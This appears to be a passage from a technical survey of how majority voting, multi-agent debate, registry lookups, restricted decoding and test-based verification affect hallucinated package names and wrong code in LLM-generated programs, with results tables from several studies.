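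A vote is less likely to catch a false package name when the request itself contains it, because every agent reads the request. When Dasu and colleagues asked models to use the nonexistent package `dotenv-vault-lite`, all but one complied, so a majority vote among any three of those models would have accepted it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight small models on requests that named nonexistent packages. Without any defence, 47% to 93% of the packages in the models' answers did not exist, depending on the model and the programming language.

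### Why models invent the same names

Churilov proposes two reasons why several models invent the same package names, but tested neither. The first is that models learn from the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name or by its import name. For instance, Python programs import Google's Protocol Buffers library as `google.protobuf`, but the package to install is called `protobuf`. A model trained on many such imports may give the package name as `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI.

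The second proposed cause is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, programs that use Ember, a JavaScript framework, import a module called `@ember/service`. The name looks like an npm package's, but the module comes with Ember's main package and cannot be installed separately. Four of the 104 shared names are Ember modules of this kind.

Another 54 shared names differ by one character from a registered name, and these account for 58% of the mentions of shared names. This suggests that models often get real names slightly wrong, but some of the near matches may be coincidences because PyPI and npm together have about five million names.

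*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) also links the invented names that models share to things that exist. Crates are packages in the Rust programming language. Some of the invented crates were real modules that the models had treated as separate crates. The average overlap between models was 0.44 for these names and 0.16 for all other invented names. Among the other names that appeared more than ten times, 39% came from another language or platform, such as `winuser` from Windows.

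The figure of 0.44 may be too high, because the rules that Zheng and colleagues describe for finding crate names would also match correct code. For example, `thread::spawn` is valid once a program has imported `std::thread`, but the rules would treat `thread` as a crate. Some of the overlap may therefore come from models writing the same correct code.

Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that they will invent different names. In Churilov's study, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.342, while the two Claude models had one of the lowest, at 0.176. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make more similar errors on multiple-choice questions, but the two Claude models did not follow that pattern with invented names.

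### Registry lookup and restricted decoding

A registry lookup takes one request per name and catches every unregistered name, including any that all five models invent. A vote needs several programs, can reject a real package because other agents chose a different one, and can still accept an invented name.

Asking another model whether a package exists is less reliable than looking it up. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was best at identifying invented names, with precision and recall both at 0.91 on names from other models and 0.89 on names it had generated itself. Asking a model to check can therefore catch many invented names, but using a different model from the one that generated them gave little advantage.

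A system can also prevent a model from writing an unregistered name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI. When the model begins a `pip install` command, PackMonitor checks which tokens could continue or complete a listed name and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry exactly.

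The next table compares this method with three others on the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues. It shows the percentage of suggested packages that did not exist.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| The model checks its own suggestions | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| The prompt includes relevant real packages | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Further training on valid suggestions | 2.7 | 10.3 |
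| Decoding restricted to real names | 0 | 0 |

Further training lowered DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score from 51.4% to 25.3%. Restricted decoding left HumanEval scores unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm, because short HumanEval problems rarely call for installing a package. In a separate test on five models, restricted decoding made responses take 7% to 28% longer.

The zeros in the table follow from PackMonitor's design and show only that the names exist. A model that has written `google-` while starting `google-protobuf` cannot go back and write `protobuf` instead. It must finish with a real name that starts with `google-`, even if that package does something else. PackMonitor also covers only `pip install` commands, so an invented name can still appear in an import statement or a file that lists a project's dependencies. Because it changes the model's probabilities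 directly, it needs more access than most commercial services offer.

Djire and colleagues compared other defences on eight small models and four programming languages. With no defence, the models invented an average of 29.7% of the packages they suggested. Adding real packages to the prompt reduced this average to 18.1%, but raised the JavaScript rate by 12.7 percentage points. Having the model check its own answer reduced the average to 25.6%.

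Always choosing the most probable token also gave 25.6%. A vote over many samples likewise favours what a model is most likely to write. The modest improvement suggests that many invented names are the model's most likely answers, and that more samples from the same model would not remove them.

None of these comparisons includes a vote among different models. Such a vote could outperform some of the weaker defences, but for unregistered names it has no advantage over a registry lookup.

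### When an attacker has registered the name

A simple lookup can't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, because the package then exists. This seems uncommon so far. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, had been registered within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. The other registrations may include researchers reserving names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began.

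Raj and Sahu report a much higher figure, with 90 of the 179 suspicious suggestions in their experiment already on PyPI. But 36 of those 90 were `pil`, the name that correct code uses to import the real Pillow library. Their system also labelled packages suspicious partly because PyPI listed few maintainers or no link to the source code, so the result does not show that attackers had registered half of the invented names.

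Details such as a package's age, number of releases and named author can still help to identify packages that need a closer look. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, combined such details with a lookup. When they gave six models 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, this method produced ten warnings that a lookup alone would have missed. The warnings concerned only two packages, and the system gave each about a 30% chance of being a hallucination or an attack. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious.

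Registration dates offer another check. Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. A lookup that applies this rule would catch names that attackers registered after that cutoff but miss any they registered before it. It would also reject legitimate new packages, including any that an agent had found by searching the web.

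A vote does not depend on the registry, so it can reject a registered name that only one model suggests. This is the only case where agreement could catch an invented package that a registry lookup misses. But an attacker has most to gain from registering a name that many models invent, because one package can then reach users of all those models, and a vote is most likely to accept such names. The security company Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 16 npm names that all five models in Churilov's study invented.

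## Experiments with agents that discuss before they answer

A vote uses the agents' first answers unchanged, so if only one of five agents applies the special rule for century years, the vote discards its program. In a discussion, which researchers call multi-agent debate, that agent could explain the rule to the others. Debate can spread mistakes as well as correct reasoning.

### One debate, round by round

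Debates differ in their details. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a common form:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' latest answers.
3. All the agents answer again at the same time, and may keep or change what they had.
4. The exchange and revision repeat for a fixed number of rounds, usually between two and five.
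5. A plurality vote on the last answers decides.

Some systems stop as soon as enough agents agree, and others let a separate judge agent pick the winner.

Suppose three agents write the leap-year function. Agents A and B check only whether 4 divides the year, while C applies the full rule and points out that 1900 was not a leap year. All three programs end up right if A and B accept the correction, but wrong if C gives way to the majority and drops the century rule. Either way, the agents agree unanimously, so a user who sees only the final programs can't tell from the agreement whether they are right. A vote on the first programs would have chosen the wrong one, but it would also have shown the two-to-one split.

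### Conversations meant to prevent invented code

ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, use communication between agents to prevent hallucinated code. In ChatDev, one agent gives an instruction and another carries it out. The second agent may invent details that the instruction leaves out, such as the exact name of a library. A step called communicative dehallucination makes it ask for those details before it writes any code. This helps if the first agent has the information, but if both agents run on the same model and neither has looked the name up, the reply may also be invented.

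Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% for MetaGPT and 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. Removing communicative dehallucination lowered every score. The scores measured whether a program contained unfinished placeholders, whether it ran, and how closely its text matched the request, but not whether it did what the user had asked for.

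MetaGPT replaces free conversation with documents in a fixed format. One agent writes the requirements, another specifies the files and interfaces, and others write code to fit them. Since every agent reads the same interface document, none has to guess what another agent named a function. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) reported in *MetaGPT* that the system solved 85.9% of HumanEval problems, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4 alone. Without the step that runs the code and returns the errors, it solved 81.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than execution, but MetaGPT also used far more computation than a single GPT-4 attempt.

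MetaGPT and ChatDev each did better in the evaluation that its own designers had set up, so neither result establishes which form of communication prevents more errors. On MetaGPT's own set of tasks, its programs scored 3.75 out of 4 for whether they ran, and ChatDev's scored 2.25.

### Debates about code

Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?*, tested debate on 250 tasks of translating a program into another programming language. Three agents spoke in turn. The first proposed a translation, the second was told to disagree, and the third reviewed both. A judge agent then chose an acceptable answer, if there was one. The agents followed this procedure first to produce a translation, then to fix its syntax, and finally to fix its behaviour. The agents read the code but did not run it.

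The study compared its results with those of PLTranslation, an existing method, using the same model. These figures come from the first version of the study, dated March 2025.

| Method | Ran without an error | Passed all tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| PLTranslation | 88% | 67% |
| Debate | 93% | 45% |
| Debate that stops at the first accepted answer | 92% | 11% |
| Debate with feedback and a new attempt | 99% | 67% |

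With debate, fewer programs crashed, but more ran and gave wrong results. Debate may have removed some invented names and other visible faults while adding logic errors, which are harder for a user to notice.

In 115 of the translation debates, the judge found no acceptable answer. Chun and colleagues classified these failures, mostly with the help of GPT-4o. In 71 of them, most agents disagreed at the start and agreed by the end, which the researchers call forceful agreement. They describe it as weak answers pulling the debate away from an acceptable one. The second agent had to disagree regardless of what it read, so some of the early disagreement was artificial. The count also doesn't show how often an agent gave up a correct program.

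The judge was unreliable too. When the debate stopped at the first answer the judge accepted, the system made about four model calls per task, just enough for three agents and one verdict. The judge must therefore have accepted nearly all of the first translations, although only 11% of the results passed the tests. Chun and colleagues suggest that the score was so low because the debate skipped the repair stages, but it skipped them because the judge accepted faulty code.

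Debate worked better when the judge could reject every answer, explain why and call for another attempt. The share of translations that passed all tests rose from 45% to 67%, and token use fell from 8.3 million to 3.4 million. Even with this change, debate only matched PLTranslation.

In the same study, agents wrote short summaries of existing code. An automatic measure of how well a summary fits the code rose from 0.39 with an earlier method to 0.91 with debate, while overlap with human-written summaries fell from 0.16 to 0.04. In 119 of the 157 failed debates about summaries, the agents began in agreement and later disagreed, a different pattern from failed debates about translation. Chun and colleagues say this is because a program can be summarised in many acceptable ways, whereas a translation must behave exactly like the original.

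*Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for writing new programs. Its system, DebateCoder, uses agents that all run on a small model with a billion parameters. It solved 70.1% of HumanEval, 8.5 percentage points more than MapCoder, another multi-agent system. The main comparisons were with MapCoder and a single direct answer, not with a vote among several separate programs, so they don't separate the effect of discussion from that of additional attempts.

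In CANDOR, the test-writing system from the first section, discussion raised the share of correct expected results by 1.4 percentage points over a majority vote, but used more computation.

### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that discussion alone should not make agents more accurate on average. In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads another agent's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

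Suppose that an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. It reads one answer from an agent with the same weights. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the first agent's probability of being right rises to 7/11. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the probability falls to 6/11. On average, nothing has changed:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

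A quantity with this property is a martingale. It may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value after the next round equals its present value. The result holds whenever an agent reads answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This is true of identical copies of a model that all read one another's answers.

A vote can still be more accurate than the individual voters, as Condorcet's theorem shows. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they instead talk until all five agree, and discussion leaves their average accuracy unchanged, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time, because the vote's advantage depended on the agents answering independently.

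The argument holds only if a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. In the model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. Real agents can read explanations, and an agent that mentions the year 1900 gives the others something to check. If correct reasons persuade more often than incorrect ones, average accuracy should rise from round to round.

In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents. On mathematics questions, communication made the groups more accurate, and agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat over the rounds of a debate. The influence of correct agents may depend on the model and the question. Even when discussion improves accuracy, a vote on the agents' first answers may improve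 it just as much.

### Debate against voting on the same questions

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, none of which involved code. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about which of two responses people prefer. Five copies of a model either voted on their first answers or debated. The table shows average accuracy for the form of debate in which every agent sees all the others' answers.

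| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote was more accurate than the debate with both models, although it needed only the five first answers and a two-round debate adds ten more. With Qwen, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote led by about 2.5 percentage points even when arithmetic was excluded.

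Giving the agents different roles did not change whether debate or voting scored higher on either of the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. On medical questions, identical Qwen agents scored 80.5% with two rounds of debate and 79.4% with a vote. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with a vote. On school mathematics, a team with roles such as mathematician and lawyer scored 93.7% with a vote and at most 89.0% with any form of debate.

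Choi and colleagues used an oracle to lock each agent's answer once it was correct, to see how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. No such oracle exists for new questions, but test cases can partly replace it for code. Two versions that used the majority's answer instead of an oracle improved on ordinary debate but, on average, did slightly worse than a vote on the agents' first answers.

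### Comparisons with an equal budget

A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so the fair comparison is with nine separate answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports this comparison for 23 small models on mathematics and general questions. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 6.6 and 5.7 points on two sets of general questions. It had no advantage over a majority vote among nine separate answers, and the vote was 2.3 points better on one of the sets of general questions. Debate also used more computation than nine separate answers, because agents reread a growing transcript in each round.

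During debate in this experiment, agents changed from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, mostly in the first exchange. When the majority was wrong at the start, teams of different models overturned it in 63.7% of cases and teams of one model in 42.9%. With these corrections, three agents were about as accurate as a vote among nine answers produced without any exchange.

The gains from debate may also come from agents having a chance to reconsider their answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates this from the effect of reading other agents' answers by having agents revise their own work in isolation. The table gives accuracy on a set of difficult general questions, with token counts in brackets.

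| Model | One attempt | Revision in isolation | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

Each model did better and used less than half as many tokens when its agents could not see one another's answers. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Ministral scored 48.3% when its agents worked in isolation and 20.7% when they debated, compared with 24.7% for a single attempt.

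These comparisons tested small models on questions with short answers. A program gives other agents more to inspect than a letter or a number does, so one agent has more opportunity to notice a fault that another has missed. The experiments therefore don't show whether debate about code could beat a vote with the same budget.

### How the group decides

The rule for ending a debate also affects its result. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules in *Voting or Consensus?*, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. Again, none of the tasks involved code.

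Under the three consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the other four rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers, with another round of discussion after a tie. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

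| Task | Type | One agent | Voting | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with a reference answer. The single agent reasoned step by step before answering. The voting column leaves out approval voting, because agents approved so many answers that 59% of those debates ended without a decision.

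Consensus rules beat voting by an average of 2.8 percentage points on knowledge tasks, while voting beat consensus rules by 13.2 on reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that requiring agreement makes agents check one another's facts, while voting lets them follow several lines of reasoning. But the results varied widely between tasks. On StrategyQA the two types of rule were almost equal, and about two thirds of voting's advantage came from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. On two of the three knowledge tasks, consensus rules beat a single agent by only about one point.

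Debates with consensus rules ended after 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for voting, so the results partly compare short debates with long ones. In a separate test on StrategyQA, adding rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it.

Two methods of protecting the agents' independence improved performance. Requiring every agent to draft an answer before reading any others raised it by up to 3.3%. Limiting communication while agents improved their answers over several rounds raised it by up to 7.4%.

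It is unclear which rule would suit programming, because one program can require both knowledge of whether a package exists and reasoning about what a function should return.

### How agents come to follow the majority

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways a group of agents can reach false consensus. Agents that share a model may make the same error from the start, as in the experiments on voting. Agents that start with different answers may also conform to what most of the others seem to believe. This second risk arises only when agents can see each other's choices, through discussion or some other means.

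Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that did very well on a simple visual test when tested alone confidently gave wrong answers under peer pressure. This conformity can also be useful, because it lets large groups of agents coordinate.

Agents can conform more when they see a running total of one another's choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. In some populations, agents could see how many recommendations each song had received. There, early recommendations attracted further ones, and the final ranking became extreme, unpredictable and increasingly unrelated to the songs' appeal. The agents were generally much more prone to this than people in a similar experiment, and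 less able to correct it. Song recommendations have no right answer, so the experiment measures how strongly agents follow one another, not how often this leads to mistakes.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, used true and false statements, such as the false claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each of eight small models estimated the probability that a statement was true, saw another agent's estimate, and then estimated again. Over 73,080 such measurements, Dhayalkar recorded how far and in which direction each model's estimate moved.

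A small drift in one exchange can decide where a whole group ends up. If each round raises the average estimate by *b*, a group that starts at *m*₀ reaches

min(1, *m*₀ + *Tb*)

after *T* rounds. For example, a group that starts at 0.30 and drifts upwards by 0.02 per round reaches 0.90 after 30 rounds, even if the statement is false and no agent has offered any evidence for it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised its estimates by an average of 0.23 for true statements and 0.25 for false ones, so it was simply assenting.

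Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the populations came to rate false statements as likely to be true. Results were similar when real groups of 12 agents exchanged estimates for eight rounds. On two false statements, the average estimate ended at 0.73 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 with Gemma 3 4B, but at 0.14 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.35 with Gemma 2 9B. Changing which agents could communicate moved a model's final estimate by at most 0.11.

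These models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and Dhayalkar cautions that the results may not apply to those larger models. Size alone did not explain the differences, since groups of Qwen2.5-7B accepted false statements that groups of the 3B version rejected. The agents also exchanged only estimates in set phrases, without arguments. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to one another's confidence, but it provides little evidence about debates in which one agent can point to a failing line of code.

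### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Abstaining when agents disagree works only if their agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measured how discussion affects that separation, using medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three agents analysed each question separately and voted. A coordinator summarised their analyses in a short report, and the agents voted again after reading it. A final model call then gave the system's answer.

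Discussion made the agents unanimous more often, but unanimity became a weaker sign that an answer was right. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The result would be 50% if agreement were unrelated to correctness. Depending on the model and the language, it was 62% to 69% for the first votes and 54% to 57% for the votes after discussion.

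Among the English questions on which all three agents finally agreed, the final answer was right in 81% to 94% of cases when they had agreed from the start, but in only 58% to 63% when they had first been split two to one. After the discussion, the two groups looked the same, as did the two leap-year debates.

Agents in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was correct. When one agent was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the first agent switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. A simulation showed that this behaviour was enough to explain the loss of information. The loss also appeared in a team of three different models, and when agents read one another's full analyses instead of a summary.

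Discussion made agreement less useful for deciding when to abstain. With Qwen3-32B on the English questions, the researchers kept the 80% of answers with the most agreement. When they ranked the answers by the first votes, 10.2% of those they kept were wrong, compared with 15.5% when they ranked the same answers by the later votes. A developer who trusts unanimity after a discussion would therefore accept more errors than one who uses the first votes.

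On the English questions, discussion was 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate than a plurality vote among five separate answers from the same model, although it used nine model calls instead of five. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference on the Vietnamese questions.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the first votes to decide when to abstain. Skipping the discussion whenever those votes were unanimous reduced the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0, and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. A coding system could similarly run the agents' first programs and record which ones behave alike before any agent reads another's work, but the researchers tested only multiple-choice questions.

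## Experiments with agents that test and review code

Agents that only discuss a program can persuade one another to accept it even when it is wrong. Running the program on a test gives them firmer evidence because it shows what the program does. But the test's reliability depends on where its expected result comes from, since an agent that writes one can get it wrong.

### Agreement between programs and tests

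In *CodeT*, researchers at Microsoft had one model write both programs and tests, and used the agreement between them to choose a program. The method has five steps:

1. The model writes many programs for the same task.
2. It writes tests from the same task description, each with an input and an expected output.
3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
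5. Each group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The system returns a program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model writes five leap-year functions and six tests. The expected answers are "no" for 2023, 1900 and 2100, and "yes" for 2024, 2000 and 1800. The answer for 1800 is wrong, because it was not a leap year. A vote among the programs alone would end in a tie, but the tests favour the correct ones.

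If the model also omits the rule about centuries when it writes the tests for 1900 and 2100, the expected answer for both will be "yes", and the wrong programs will win even though the programs haven't changed.

| What the programs do | Programs | Tests passed, one wrong test | Score | Tests passed, three wrong tests | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apply the full rule | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
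| Check only whether 4 divides the year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Reject every century year | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Running the code can't reveal this error, because the programs and the tests share the same misreading.

In one of the real cases in *CodeT*, programs with a similar misreading scored highest. The task was to sort a list in an order that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs added up every value from the first to the last and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 474 because there was one fewer of them. In another case, 30 programs that mishandled a boundary value passed 226 tests, while 61 correct programs passed only 218 but scored higher because there were more of them.

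The next table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved. The middle column gives results for AlphaCode's method, which returns a program from the largest group with matching outputs.

| Model | One program | Largest group | CodeT | CodeT with tests from code-davinci-002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
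| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 44.5 | 47.1 |
| CodeGen 16B | 29.7 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 47.7 |
| InCoder 6B | 16.4 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 26.8 |

With code-davinci-002, agreement among programs added 8.1 percentage points and the generated tests added another 10.7, without anyone supplying correct answers. For four of the five models, the tests added more than agreement did. Better tests helped the weaker models further, so the accuracy of the tests' expected results matters as well as the amount of agreement.

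These models are far weaker than current ones, and the gain was small on hard problems. The success rate on the competition-level problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises, rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. With code-cushman-001, CodeT failed to select a correct program that was available on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The researchers attributed about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the task.

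*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) later applied the same idea to tests, using agreement between programs and tests to discard tests that are probably invalid. This should remove isolated mistakes, but a test based on a common misreading of the task could be kept because many programs would pass it.

### Separate agents for code and tests

CodeT samples its programs and tests separately, but many coding systems have one agent write a program and then its tests in the same conversation. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits these jobs between two agents. A programmer agent writes the code, while a test designer sees only the task description and writes tests for ordinary, extreme and very large inputs. A script runs the tests and sends any errors back to the programmer, which can revise the program up to five times.

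The system accepts a program once it passes every test, so acceptance means that the programmer and the test designer agree. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Arrangement | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programmer alone | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Programmer reads the designer's tests but cannot run them | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Script runs only the examples in the task description | 64.6 | 69.3 |
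| One agent writes both the code and the tests | 71.3 | 79.4 |
| Separate agents, with the script running the designer's tests | 79.9 | 89.9 |

On HumanEval, reading the tests without running them added 3.0 percentage points, and running only the few given examples added 3.6. Running the designer's tests added 18.9, much more than the other two gains combined. A model that can't run a test has to guess the result, and running code helps little unless a test exposes the fault.

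Separating the agents also made the tests more accurate. On HumanEval, 87.8% of the tests written by a separate test designer were correct, compared with 61.0% when one agent wrote both the code and the tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent that overlooks an unusual case in its code is likely to overlook it in its tests too. The test designer also had carefully written instructions, which may explain some of the difference. Both agents used the same model, so separating them kept the code from influencing the tests, but errors the model tends to make could still affect both.

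About one in eight of the designer's tests was still wrong, and a wrong test can lead the programmer to break a correct program. *TDD-Agent* (2026) therefore lets an agent revise the tests as well as the code after a failure. This helps when the test is wrong, but the agent can also end up with the same mistake in both the test and the code, so that the test passes.

Tests written by agents may also become less useful as programs improve because, according to *ACE*, they increasingly confirm that the code is right instead of exposing the remaining faults. *ACE* therefore trains a model to find inputs that make programs crash or run forever. These failures can be detected without knowing the correct output, but this method would miss a program that runs normally and returns the wrong answer.

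### Two models that attack each other's code

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *DebateCoder*, used tests as the arguments in a debate between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Their system shares only its name with the small-model DebateCoder from the previous section. Each model writes a program and repairs it using the sample tests in the problem statement. The debate then proceeds in rounds:

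1. Each model studies the other's program and writes an input that might make it fail.
2. A computer runs both programs on these inputs.
3. Each model compares the programs and their outputs, then revises its own program.

The inputs come without expected outputs, so when the programs' outputs differ, the models have to determine which program, if either, is right. If both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the mistake goes unnoticed.

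Chen and colleagues tested the system on 100 APPS problems at each of three difficulty levels. The table shows how many problems Claude solved with each method in the best of several runs.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 45 | 42 | 33 |
| Debate without running code | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| One model that refines its own answers | 57 | 54 | 35 |
| One model with a debugger | 54 | 55 | 39 |
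| DebateCoder | 57 | 55 | 41 |

DebateCoder solved 5 to 10 more problems at each level than the debate without execution. But it solved no more introductory or interview problems than the best single-model method, and only two more at competition level. On CodeContests, another set of contest problems, it beat the best single-model method by about three percentage points.

Much of Claude's improvement came before the debate began. On introductory problems, its programs initially passed an average of 64.6% of tests, rising to 72.6% after the repair with sample tests, 78.2% after one round of debate and 79.3% after six. GPT-4o-mini gained more from the debate than from the initial repair, perhaps because it had access to a stronger model's program.

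The debate itself had some effect. Claude did better when debating GPT-4o-mini than when debating a second copy of itself, even though GPT-4o-mini is the weaker programmer. Replacing the tests with written criticism lowered the scores. In one example, models that only discussed a program argued about its speed and missed that it read its input incorrectly. DebateCoder's tests exposed this error.

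DebateCoder used half of the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop and whether to keep a revision, and the researchers scored its programs on the other half. The system might do worse in ordinary use, where such tests are rare.

### A panel that predicts the right output

Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should do. CANDOR, the Java test-writing system from the first section, uses a panel of agents to work out the latter. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that takes a list of numbers and adds them up after changing some of them. It should square a number if its position, counting from zero, is a multiple of 3, and cube it if the position is a multiple of 4 but not of 3. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the right answer is

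1 + 2 + 3 + 4² + 5³ = 147.

The program in the example returns 27 because a bug prevents it from ever cubing a number. CANDOR drafts its tests from the program's code, so the draft lists 27 as the expected result. The panel then checks the draft against the written description of the function and corrects the expected result to 147.

The table shows the percentage of expected results that were right, adding two sets of harder programs to the results from the first section.

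| Arrangement | HumanEvalJava | LeetCode, medium | LeetCode, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One panel member | 82.4 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Majority vote among three | 89.6 | 91.0 | 87.7 |
| Full panel | 91.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |

Removing the panel lowered performance by between 6.7 and 8.6 percentage points. A simple vote retained at least 73% of the panel's gain on each set. The full panel eliminated about half of the wrong expected results on the first two sets and about 40% on the third.

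Running the code can't explain this gain, because the panel members judge each expected result by reasoning from the description. CANDOR is therefore the clearest evidence here that agreement itself can reduce hallucination. When Xu and colleagues introduced bugs into the medium LeetCode programs, the panel still got 91.1% of the expected results right.

The programs averaged about 40 lines and used no external libraries. All the panel members were copies of one model, so they could all misread the description in the same way. The remaining errors also add up over many tests. If 9% of expected results are wrong and the errors are independent, a correct program has a 61% chance of failing at least one of ten tests.

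### Collaboration with a debugger

In *Enhancing LLM Code Generation*, Ashrafi, Bouktif and Mediani (2025) measured the effects of teamwork among agents and of running the code separately. They tested 19 models in several arrangements. In the team, an analyst agent planned the program, a coder wrote it, and a tester reviewed it and suggested changes up to three times. To add execution, they used a debugger that ran the program on the benchmark's visible tests. When a test failed, the debugger recorded the values of variables at each stage, and the model used these to find and repair the fault.

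The table shows the average percentage of problems solved. Some of the averages were calculated from the published results for each model.

| Arrangement | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| Team of three | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Debugger | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Team of three, then debugger | 64.8 | 57.6 |

The debugger produced nearly all the gain. On HumanEval, the team alone added 0.7 percentage points to a single agent's score, while the debugger alone added 7.4. On HumanEval+, which has many more tests per problem, the team did slightly worse than a single agent. The team also averaged 48 minutes per run, compared with 31 for the debugger and 8 for a single agent.

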